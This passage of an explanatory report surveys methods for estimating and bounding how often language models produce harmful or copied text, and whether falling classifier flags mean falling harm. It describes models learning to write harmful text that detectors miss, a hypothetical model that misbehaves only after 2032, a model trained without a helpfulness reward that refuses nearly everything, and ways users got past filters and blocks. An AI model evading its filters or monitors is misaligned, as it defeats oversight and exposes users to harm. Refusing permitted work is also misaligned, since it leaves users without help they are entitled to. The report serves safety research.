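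Experiments with Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B, on subjects such as explosives and bank robbery, produced very small lower bounds. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the highest was about 1.3 in a million. Plain sampling found nothing harmful with the same budget, but judging by the reported upper limits, that was enough for only about 11 to 95 ordinary answers. Those upper limits were between 3.8% and 28%, so the true probability could still be anywhere in a very wide range.

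None of these bounds would show that a model exceeds a limit of 0.01%, but they are more informative for large numbers of users. If a million people asked the bank robbery question under the settings that gave the highest bound, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be at least 74%. The search also produces the harmful answers, which a developer can use for further training.

The proof assumes that if the detector marks the beginning of an answer as harmful, it will also mark the full answer as harmful, whatever follows. Most of the experiments used a list of three terms as the detector, which always satisfies this assumption. However, such a list also marks an answer that mentions a dangerous chemical only to warn against it. A classifier might correctly leave that answer unmarked but break the assumption in other cases. For example, a text may begin with a false cure for cancer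 and go on to explain why it doesn't work. If the search counted that beginning as harmful, the "lower bound" could be higher than the true probability.

### Rare outputs across random prompts

In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random prompt leads a model to output one particular token, rather than how likely one particular prompt is to get a harmful answer. They ran the models at temperature zero, so each prompt had one answer. Their prompts were sequences of randomly chosen tokens, such as fragments of Python code or English words, and their models had only one, two or four layers.

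The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton determined them from about 4.3 billion random prompts, then tested methods that could run the model only 65,536 times. Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the prompts instead of the answers. They search for prompts that make the target token more likely, sample those more often, and use weights to correct for the oversampling.

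Another method works even if none of the sampled prompts produces the target token. It records the model's internal state for each random prompt and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the token. 65,536 states give about 4.3 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only approximately true.

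Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both approaches did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't have to find a prompt that produces the output. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding a prompt with a given output would be practically impossible, yet the probability of that output would be easy to estimate. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives an example closer to safety, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling today's conversations wouldn't reveal how the model behaves after that.

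The best estimator also depends on how much underestimates matter relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and then estimates zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The method of recombining internal states avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu developed a less biased alternative, which did better on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

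Their method, like the one in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer, one can find the length that 10% of answers exceed, generate more prompts whose answers exceed it, and then find the length that 10% of those answers exceed. After three steps, one answer in 1,000 exceeds the last length. If a quarter of those answers also exceed the length of interest, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025%.

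Eshra and colleagues' method needs only a model's answers, so they could also test two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested these models for excessively long answers, not harmful ones, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are artificial token sequences, and the results depend on how they generate the sequences. They describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

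### Forecasts from a small test

In 2025, Jones and colleagues studied random prompts and random answers together. They measured the probability of a harmful answer for each of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then used these probabilities to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts of the same kind. To check the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances.

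Let *Q(n)* be the per-prompt probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large *n*, −ln Q(n) follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = A × n⁻ᵏ

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern under fairly general conditions. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies the logarithm of *Q* by the same factor. The researchers fit *A* and *k* to the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the following example, the first two values come from a test of 1,000 prompts and the others are forecasts:

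| One prompt in | Reaches a probability of |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The logarithm shrinks by a third from the first row to the second, and the forecast continues that trend. The forecast depends heavily on a few observations. If the second value had been 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for one prompt in a million would have dropped from 6.5% to 1.2%.

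Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful sentence to within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% refer to the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

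In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Checking whole answers comes closer to measuring what a developer wants to know, but it took at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions. Angell and colleagues propose their importance sampling as a way to estimate the probabilities of actual harm that such forecasts need, with less computation.

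They also made a simpler forecast of their own. If a share *s* of tested prompts has a per-prompt probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts will exceed it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If *s* is 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed the threshold. The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they had divided the paraphrases at random, so almost every request appeared in both groups in different words. The test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it doesn't establish how well the method would work for new requests.

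Neither group tested what happens when the kind of prompt changes after release. Jones and colleagues assume future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones and warn that attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest repeating the forecast while a model is in use, with new prompts from real traffic. A developer could then notice, before a harmful answer appears, that the highest probabilities are rising.

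## Can the probability of a specific output be bounded?

A developer who knows exactly which text a model must not produce can set the probability of that text to zero. If the text has too many variants to list, the developer can instead cap their combined probability by keeping the model close to another model that rarely produces any of them.

### Masking and resampling

Masking, the token ban from the Taboo experiment, sets to zero the probability of any token that would complete the forbidden text. Resampling lets the model finish its output, then discards it and starts again if it contains the forbidden text.

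*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla et al., 2024) compares masking and resampling on an imaginary model that writes two tokens, each A or B with equal probability. AA, AB, BA and BB therefore each have a probability of 25%. If the developer forbids AA, a masked model still begins with A half of the time and must then continue with B, so the probability of AB rises to 50% while BA and BB stay at 25%. With resampling, each of the three permitted texts has a probability of one third.

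The distortion is worse when the permitted continuation is unlikely. If the model followed A with B once in 10,000 times, AB should make up about 0.01% of the output, but masking would raise it to 50%. Resampling avoids this because it scales up all permitted completions by the same factor, as exponential reweighting does in the limit of a hard ban.

Resampling is cheap if the forbidden text is rare. If one completion in 10,000 contains it, the model writes only 0.01% more drafts. It becomes very slow when nearly every draft breaks the rule. If each token causes a violation with probability *e*, a completion of *d* tokens takes on average

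1 / (1 − e)ᵈ

drafts. For 200 tokens, that is about 7.5 drafts if *e* is 1%, but about 28,500 if it is 5%.

ASAp, an improved version of resampling, removes the probability of each discarded completion so that the model can't generate it again, but it still restarts from the first token after every error. Melcer and colleagues' method, AprAD, usually goes back only part of the way. When the model writes AA, the software removes AA's probability and recomputes the others. The probability that the first token is A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the software keeps the first A with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 and otherwise replaces it with B. As a result, AB appears about 42% of the time and the other two allowed outputs about 29% each, which is closer to the ideal than masking gets.

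The researchers tested the methods on two kinds of task. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral answered 25 prompts, such as a request to describe elephants without using the letter E, and four AI researchers rated the texts. In the second, the 15-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 wrote Python programs, and a detector checked them for calls to functions that don't exist. The results for code cover the 233 programming tasks on which the methods produced different programs.

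| Method | Text quality (1 to 5) | Model runs per token, texts | Programs that passed their tests | Model runs per token, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 4.68 | 1.0 | 21.4% | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 1.0 | 22.1% | 1.01 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 4.2 | 25.9% | 1.08 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 321 | 26.1% | 1.56 |

Under masking, the model often got around the ban with misspellings or with Cyrillic letters that look like the forbidden one. In its instructions for tying a tie, written without the letter I, it called the tie a "necktube". ASAp scored badly on the texts because the researchers stopped it after 2,000 model runs, when its tie instructions had got as far as "To create". On the programs, where errors were less frequent, ASAp worked well, and AprAD was nearly as good with less computation.

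Resampling also wastes less work if a filter can spot a bad draft early. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) had a large model write small filter programs from examples of other models' mistakes. When a filter flags a draft, the software abandons it immediately and starts another. Among summaries of human-resources conversations, the filters caught 56% to 95% of those that leaked private data, depending on the model. They also caught 4% to 99% of faulty TypeScript programs.

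### Near-copies survive an exact block

Exact blocking works poorly when the aim is to block a text's content rather than its precise wording. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter called MemFree to stop models from copying their training data. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether the last ten tokens would match a sequence from the training data, and masks the token if they would.

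MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports a match where there is none but never misses a stored sequence. The filter for 800 gigabytes of training text took up only 1.6 gigabytes, partly because it left out rarely repeated sequences. Models are less likely to memorise these sequences, but the guarantee does not cover them.

The researchers gave GPT-Neo models 50 tokens of training text and had them generate the next 50. MemFree made the continuations much less similar to the originals, but similarity stayed around 0.6 for models of all sizes. The researchers count anything above 0.75 as a copy. Some outputs were still nearly identical to the original, with perhaps one token changed after every ten. Models also misspelled words, altered spaces or wrote "&" for "and".

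Masking makes such near-copies more likely. It moves the probability of the forbidden text to texts with the same beginning, and a model that has memorised a passage can change one token and then continue the passage. Discarding the whole completion would avoid that shift, but a paraphrase would still pass an exact-match check.

Users can also get a near-copy by changing the prompt. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With this option on, it did not complete a famous function from the video game Quake. When the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot wrote the function with French names. Users could get around a block on one wording of a dangerous recipe in the same way.

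### A cap relative to a safe model

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a limit that covers paraphrases without listing them. They compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work during training. Let *s(x | c)* be a completion's probability under the safe model. The actual model is *k*-near access-free if, for every completion,

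p(x | c) ≤ 2ᵏ × s(x | c)

Adding up this inequality over any set of completions *E* gives

p(E | c) ≤ 2ᵏ × s(E | c)

*E* can contain every text that is substantially similar to a certain novel. If *k* is 10 and the safe model produces such a text with probability one in a billion, the actual model does so with probability at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one half, and train a model on each. For any work, the model that has not seen it serves as the safe one. The developer then combines the two models, *s₁* and *s₂*:

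p(x | c) = min(s₁(x | c), s₂(x | c)) / Z

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since *p* is never more than *s₁*/*Z* or *s₂*/*Z*, *k* is at most log₂(1/*Z*). Suppose each model outputs a different memorised poem half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. Taking the minimum removes both poems and leaves a *Z* of 1/2, so *k* is 1.

Computing *Z* for long texts is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues also offer a version based on resampling. It draws completions from an ordinary model and rejects any that is more than 2ᵗ times as likely under that model as under at least one of the safe models. If a share *ν* of the completions passes, *k* is at most *t* + log₂(1/*ν*). For example, if *t* is 10 and half the completions pass, *k* is at most 11.

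This was tested on an image generator after many copies of two pictures were added to its training data. The filter rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images that it let through copied either picture. The threshold *t* was 500, which allows a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, but the cap is still tiny because the estimated probability that a safe model would produce an exact copy is roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The cap applies only to copies that match in every pixel, and near-copies are far more likely.

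### When the cap allows copying

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still copy a work word for word. Suppose a user describes the ideas of a poem without quoting it. One of the two underlying models has seen the poem and always recites it, while the other would write it with probability one in a billion. The minimum of their probabilities is zero for every text except the poem, so dividing by *Z* raises the poem's probability from one in a billion to 1. The inequality still holds, but *k* is about 30 for this prompt, and 2³⁰ times one in a billion is more than 1, so the inequality doesn't limit the poem's probability.

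A fixed *k* prevents this, but Cohen shows that it may still fail over many prompts. For example, a safe model might answer every prompt with a random 0 or 1, while the actual model answers prompt 1 with the first bit of a protected text, prompt 2 with the second bit, and so on. Each answer is twice as likely as under the safe model, so *k* is 1. A user who sends prompts 1 to 1,000 gets the first 1,000 bits of the text.

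Cohen also reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that copying a work is still infringement even if you could have copied it from somewhere else. Vyas and colleagues leave open whether courts will accept their criterion.

Cohen's alternative takes the user's whole interaction with the model into account. It protects people who would be unlikely to copy a work if they used a model that had not learned from it. Let β be the probability that such a person would copy by accident, and *N* the number of protected works in the training data. Cohen proves that the real probability of copying is at most about

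e^ε × β × N

if no protected expression appears in more than one training item and the developer uses differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of each item, with ε as the limit. If ε is 5 and *N* is 200,000, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen's own example gives about one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor e^ε.) Cohen calls the result mostly of theoretical interest, because the bound grows with the number of works.

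### Limits on the average divergence

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) turns near access-freeness into a practical way of generating text. At each token, the method blends a strong model that may have memorised protected books with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It moves as close to the strong model as a budget allows and saves unused budget for later tokens. Across six pairs of models, it closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the strong model and the safe one, and its text remained almost as fluent and factual as the strong model's.

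The budget in He et al. mainly limits KL divergence, an average over the model's outputs, rather than the largest value of ln(p/s) for any output. This makes the guarantee much weaker for a specific text, as Vijayavallabh (2026) calculates for passages from protected novels in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*. The safe model's probability for a typical 50-token passage is e⁻¹⁵⁹·⁸, or about 10⁻⁶⁹. If the budgeted model always wrote that passage, its divergence from the safe model would be 159.8 nats. He et al.'s setting of 3 nats per token allows 600 nats over 200 tokens, so the guarantee doesn't rule out copying the passage every time.

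At 0.5 nats per token, the budget is 100 nats, and the model could still produce the passage 63% of the time. The completions that copy it use 159.8 nats each and the others use almost none, so the average is about 100. If the 100-nat limit applied to each completion instead of the average, the probability of the passage would be at most e¹⁰⁰ × e⁻¹⁵⁹·⁸, or about 10⁻²⁶.

A model with an empty guarantee doesn't necessarily copy. In Vijayavallabh's tests, copying began only when the budget per token was close to the amount needed to reproduce the passages. But at 0.5 nats per token, where the guarantee at least keeps the probability of copying below 1, judge models rated the blended text no better than the safe model's own.

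### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a similar cap for systems that choose actions by their score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose task is to win money on the stock market, with a score that ignores whether it causes a crash. The highest-scoring action may then be one that causes a crash. Taylor's quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people normally take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities.

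For any event *E* with base probability *P(E)*, the probability under the quantilizer is

P(E | top q) = P(E and top q) / q ≤ P(E) / q

The inequality holds because "E and top q" can't be more likely than *E* alone. If *q* is 0.01 and the base probability of a disaster is one in a million, the quantilizer causes a disaster with probability at most one in 10,000. The probability reaches this bound when every disastrous action is in the top 1%. In near access-freeness terms, *k* is log₂(100), or about 6.6.

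The same argument limits average harm to 1/*q* times its base value, if harm is never negative. A smaller *q* allows higher scores but also raises the cap. If *q* were one in a million, the cap in this example would be 1.

The post *when to use quantilization* describes when this guarantee is the best available. The score may omit ways an action is bad, but not ways it is good. The people who provide the base distribution must also recognize the mistakes they often make, since a quantilizer can repeat those mistakes even more often.

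Quantilizing may work less well for a system that acts over many steps. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. Suppose an agent divides its time equally among 1,000 situations that each appear to give a reward of at least 0.9, but ten of them actually give none. Its average true reward is still at least 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The guarantee becomes much weaker if the agent can't stay in high-reward situations for long.

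Vijayavallabh applies a method closely related to the quantilizer to text. The safe model writes *n* drafts, and any rule may choose which one the user gets. A text can reach the user only if it is among the drafts, so its probability is at most *n* times its probability in a single draft. With 64 drafts, the cap for the typical novel passage is about 10⁻⁶⁸, however long the answer is. But the user never gets anything better than the safe model's best draft, and in one set-up the drafts took about 22 times as much computation as anchored decoding.

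### Rare events and repeated use

These caps are only useful if the event is already rare under the reference distribution:

| Probability under the reference | Cap for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Cap for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 10 million | About one in a million |
| One in a million | One in 10,000 | About 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | None |
| 1% | None | None |

Rarity also depends on the prompt. Vyas and colleagues point out that even the safe model will print a protected text if a user pastes it into the prompt and asks for it back. They accept this because the user is then responsible for the copying. But dangerous instructions do the same harm whoever is responsible. The reference model would have to be unlikely to give them however the request is worded, and leaving one document out of its training data won't achieve that if the same information appears in many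 others.

A developer can test the reference model by sampling. If *N* answers to a prompt contain no copy of a text, the one-sided 95% limit described earlier is about 3/N. Choosing among *n* drafts raises the limit to 3n/N. Vijayavallabh calculates that with 64 drafts, a developer needs 19,200 samples without a copy to show that the probability is below 1%. The result holds only for the tested prompt.

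Repeated use weakens the caps in two ways. The chance that at least one answer contains the forbidden text grows with each try, as it does for any model. The caps can also multiply if the harm is spread over several answers. Each choice among 64 drafts uses up to ln 64, or about 4.2 nats. After 38 answers, the total can reach 158 nats, just below the 159.8 nats of the typical passage. From the 39th answer, the guarantee no longer rules out that a user has obtained the whole passage in pieces. Vijayavallabh considers this a risk mainly if the rule for choosing drafts is coordinated with the user.

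A quantilizer gives a tighter bound when it chooses a whole plan than when it chooses one action at a time. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps and has a base probability of one in a million. A quantilizer that picks each step from the top 1% can multiply that probability by 100 three times, so it could be as high as 1. If it picks the complete plan from the top 1% of plans, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

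## Does a low rate of flags mean a low rate of harm?

A fall in flags means a proportional fall in harm only if the detector keeps catching the same share of harmful content. The detector may not recognise some kinds of harm. Other harm depends on who is asking, or on several answers combined, so no single text looks wrong. A model trained to avoid flags may also learn to write harmful text that the detector misses.

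Suppose a million completions include 10,000 harmful ones that the detector flags and 1,000 that it misses. To keep things simple, it never flags a harmless one. Training then halves the first number and doubles the second:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 10,000 (1%) | 5,000 (0.5%) | −50% |
| Harmful and missed | 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,000 (0.2%) | +100% |
| All harmful | 11,000 (1.1%) | 7,000 (0.7%) | −36% |
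| Missed share of all harm | 9% | 29% | |

The training halved the number of flags but reduced harm by a smaller proportion. If missed completions had risen to 6,000, flags would still have halved, but harm would not have fallen.

Correcting the flagged rate for the detector's sensitivity still underestimates the harmful rate if the developer measured the sensitivity before training and it has since dropped. The detector caught 91% of harmful completions before training and now catches 71%. Dividing the new flagged rate of 0.5% by 91% gives a harmful rate of 0.55%, but the true rate is 0.7%.

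### Harm the detector doesn't recognise

The rate of flags leaves out any harm in outputs that the classifier passes, yet researchers often treat it as a direct measure of harm. *SEDATE* (2026), for example, presents a method that alters selected neurons to make models less aggressive. After the change, the share of outputs that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 marked as unsafe fell by 40 percentage points for one Mistral model in English. A drop that large probably reflects a real improvement, but the amount of harm left in the outputs that Llama Guard 3 passed is unknown.

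Flags can also rise when answers get better. *DART* (2026) trains models to acknowledge differences between groups of people where those differences matter. In one set of answers, the share flagged as hateful rose from 28.4% to 68.4% after training, while the share of appropriate answers rose from 61.2% to 91.2% and the median toxicity score fell. A good answer often had to name a group or repeat a hateful claim to refute it. The researchers chose these answers because their hate scores had risen the most, so the typical effect is smaller.

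Disguised requests are especially difficult to detect. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested Latent Guard, a monitor that uses a model's internal state to judge whether a request is harmful, on disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. For every model, the monitor flagged roughly the same share of harmless requests as harmful ones. A flag was therefore almost no evidence that a disguised request was harmful, at least at the monitor's published threshold.

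A monitor can also have a high catch rate but add little protection, if it mostly catches requests that the model already refuses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports this problem. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a monitor catches 90% of the refused ones but only 20% of those the model answers. The monitor catches 830 requests in all, or 83%, but only 20 of the 100 that the model answers.

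The same paper shows how much a detector's performance depends on its training examples. In one version, the harmless examples all came from safe requests that contained a harm-related word, and none were ordinary text. The resulting detector gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score close to 1. Its threshold had to rise to 0.9995, and it then caught only 40% of harmful requests, and only 18% on outside data.

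### Harm that no single text contains

A detector can miss harm that depends on context. In a story where the narrator fires a gun at a man, the next sentence might be "It had the effect that you'd expect." An early classifier from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, accepted that sentence as free of injury, which it is when read on its own. Similarly, the lethal dose of a common medicine is routine information for a nurse but dangerous for someone who is suicidal, and a detector that receives only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

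Harm can also build up over many answers. A chatbot might advise someone to eat slightly less every day for a month. Each message would be acceptable on its own, but together they would add up to a starvation diet. The flagged rate would be zero, and so would the harmful rate if human reviewers judged one message at a time. Reviewers and detectors that receive the whole conversation can catch some of these cases, but not if the user spreads the questions over several accounts or services.

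### A model that should never describe an injury

In 2021, Redwood set out to build a system that would continue stories without ever describing an injury. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a future AI system must never cause. The team chose injuries because people can recognise them fairly easily, although no formula defines them.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model fine-tuned on fan fiction received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters, trained on 166,210 labelled examples, then scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce or worsen an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

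The researchers set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. A sentence passed only if the classifier estimated the chance of an injury at below about 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Even so, readers preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many ways, so discarding good sentences lowers its quality little. The same threshold could lower quality far more on questions that have only one right answer.

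The filter reduced the share of sentences involving an injury from about 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. That estimate is based on only two injuries that the classifier missed, out of 2,447 in a random test set of 100,033 examples. The researchers weighted each miss because the system keeps drawing drafts until one passes the filter. If only one in 50 drafts passes for some prompt, a missed injury on that prompt counts 50 times. The 95% interval ran from zero to 0.007%, but the researchers warn that the true rate could be substantially higher if their sample happened to contain none of the heavily weighted misses.

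The researchers tested four versions of the classifier, and only four injurious sentences got past any of them. None described an injury directly. In one, a character who has just said she won't die forgotten adds "Not like Alex", which implies Alex is dead. In another, a character mentions someone's past life. The researchers found some of the four ambiguous.

The versions differed in how much adversarial training they had received, that is, training on examples people wrote to fool the classifier. Contractors first wrote these examples unaided, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Later the contractors used a tool that suggested word substitutions to lower the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues report that by the final version, the average time to find a new failure had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On random stories, adversarial training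 made no measurable difference, since every version missed only two or three injuries, too few to distinguish the versions.

The team later conceded that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. The filter failed on about one in 33,000 ordinary sentences, but after the paper came out, a team member who was trying to beat it took about 40 minutes to write an example in which a character plainly dies on the spot. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass.

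Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that software can check. Others have since developed classifiers into safeguards for general-purpose models. Ball and Haupt (2026) mention two examples in *Don't Walk the Line*. Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, are trained using a set of written rules and can check text while the model is still writing. A successor from 2026 passes a conversation to a second classifier only if the first gives an uncertain result.

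### Training a model against its filter

Redwood originally planned to train the story-writing model against the classifier, so that its outputs would rarely need filtering, but never did. Training against a classifier is common elsewhere, and it can produce the pattern in the opening example. When a user asks for harmful instructions, the model can refuse, give them plainly, or give them in words that the classifier misses. If training rewards helpfulness and penalises flags, the third option may earn the most reward.

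Halving the flagged rate with GDC's reweighting would make the harmful completions that go unflagged only 1.005 times as likely. If they become twice as likely, training must have raised their probability relative to other unflagged completions.

Ball and Haupt are concerned with text close to the filter's threshold. If a model loses reward only when the filter blocks its text, training does not push scores further below the threshold once the text passes. The filter makes the most mistakes near the threshold. Suppose its scores are accurate, so that 30% of texts with a score of 0.3 are harmful, and that it blocks every text scoring 0.5 or higher. It then misclassifies half of the texts that score 0.5, but only 5% of those that score 0.05 or 0.95.

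Their method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards distance from the threshold:

reward = helpfulness + |filter score − 0.5|

A score of 0.05 earns the same bonus as a score of 0.95, so the model is rewarded for writing clearly harmful text as well as clearly safe text. This makes sense only while the filter is in place to reliably block the harmful text. Someone who ran the model without the filter could get more blatant harm than before.

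Ball and Haupt trained four open models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would have received, counting a blocked answer as harmless and useless:

| Model | Helpfulness (1 to 4), before → after | Harmfulness (0 to 3), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 2.26 | 0.27 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.75 | 0.19 → 0.04 |
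| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.66 | 0.07 → 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.71 | 0.14 → 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models, and helpfulness barely changed except for a gain in the smallest one. These results show that Boundary Guidance can work. But the models were compared with the original models behind the same filter, not with models trained simply to avoid it, so the experiment doesn't test whether ordinary training against a filter pushes text towards the threshold. Each result also comes from a single training run with answers of at most 96 tokens.

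Two variations show how such a reward can go wrong. When the researchers left out the helpfulness term, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. In the other variation, they rewarded the models for answering unsafe requests in a clearly unsafe way, to make those answers easier for the filter to catch. For Qwen2.5-14B, the number of blocked answers rose from 33 to 305, but the model produced so much more harmful content that the harmfulness of what users received also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27.

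### Does an independent judge settle the matter?

GPT-4.1 was not used in training, so the models could not learn its particular weaknesses. Its ratings are therefore much better evidence than a fall in Llama Guard 2's own flags would be. But GPT-4.1 and Llama Guard 2 may miss the same kinds of harm. If neither detects subtly wrong medical advice, training could make such advice more common and GPT-4.1's ratings would still improve. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method might produce more outputs that the filter confidently misclassifies.

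They repeated part of the evaluation with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This covered the models trained without the helpfulness term:

| Model | Change in helpfulness, GPT-4.1 | Change in helpfulness, Gemini | Change in harmfulness, GPT-4.1 | Change in harmfulness, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.73 | −0.84 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
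| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

Both judges found less harm in every case, which supports the safety result. They disagreed about usefulness for two of the four models, so the claim that safety improved without any loss of usefulness depends partly on the choice of judge. The harm scores are averages of severity, so they don't show how many answers were harmful.

### Why no filter works in every case

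A perfect output filter for every possible model probably can't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported a mathematical argument for this, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about output filters in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. For any language model, there is a second model, about equally fast, and some measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Like Latent Guard with disguised requests, the filter could then block 90% of the harmful outputs only by blocking about 90% of the safe ones.

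The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know how the puzzle was made. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security depends on unproven assumptions.

The theorem concerns a worst case in which the model and the measure of harm are both chosen to defeat the filter, and neither the model nor the filter can compute that measure. The paper notes that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't apply to a filter for slurs. The theorem is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a long business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. It doesn't show how often ordinary models produce undetectable harm. Where such harm occurs, calibrating the filter's threshold would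 not help, because the people labelling the calibration examples could not recognise it either.

Ball and colleagues also tested two existing filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, using models that others had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts, then 59% to 67% of the answers to those prompts. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the prompts, then 83% to 90% of the answers. The researchers didn't report how many of the answers were actually harmful, so the answer percentages are not miss rates. Each filter also checked only answers to prompts it had already let through. The results show that these two fairly small filters from 2024 are easy to get past, which would be true whether or not the theorem held.

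### Checking what the flags leave out

An imperfect filter can still prevent most harm. Redwood's filter reduced how often injuries appeared in ordinary stories by a factor of about 800, although a determined person could get past it in under an hour. That reduction is a large benefit if most harmful answers come from ordinary use, but it is much less reassuring if an attacker needs only one success.

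To find out how much harm a filter misses, people have to label many outputs that it did not flag, and repeat this after each round of training. In the opening example, the missed harm doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of completions. If reviewers checked 10,000 random unflagged completions before training and 10,000 after, they would typically find 10 harmful ones and then 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If they checked 30,000 each time, they would typically find 30 and then 60, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 500.

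A second detector that isn't used in training can reduce the amount of labeling needed. Suppose it catches 80% of the harmful completions that the first detector misses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among the completions that the first detector passed, it would flag 10,690 before training, 800 of them harmful, and 11,530 after training, 1,600 of them harmful. The number of flags rises by only 8%, which is easy to overlook. But people who reviewed 1,000 flags from before training and 1,000 from after would typically find about 75 harmful completions in the first group and 139 in the second. This shows a clear increase with 2,000 labels instead of 60,000.

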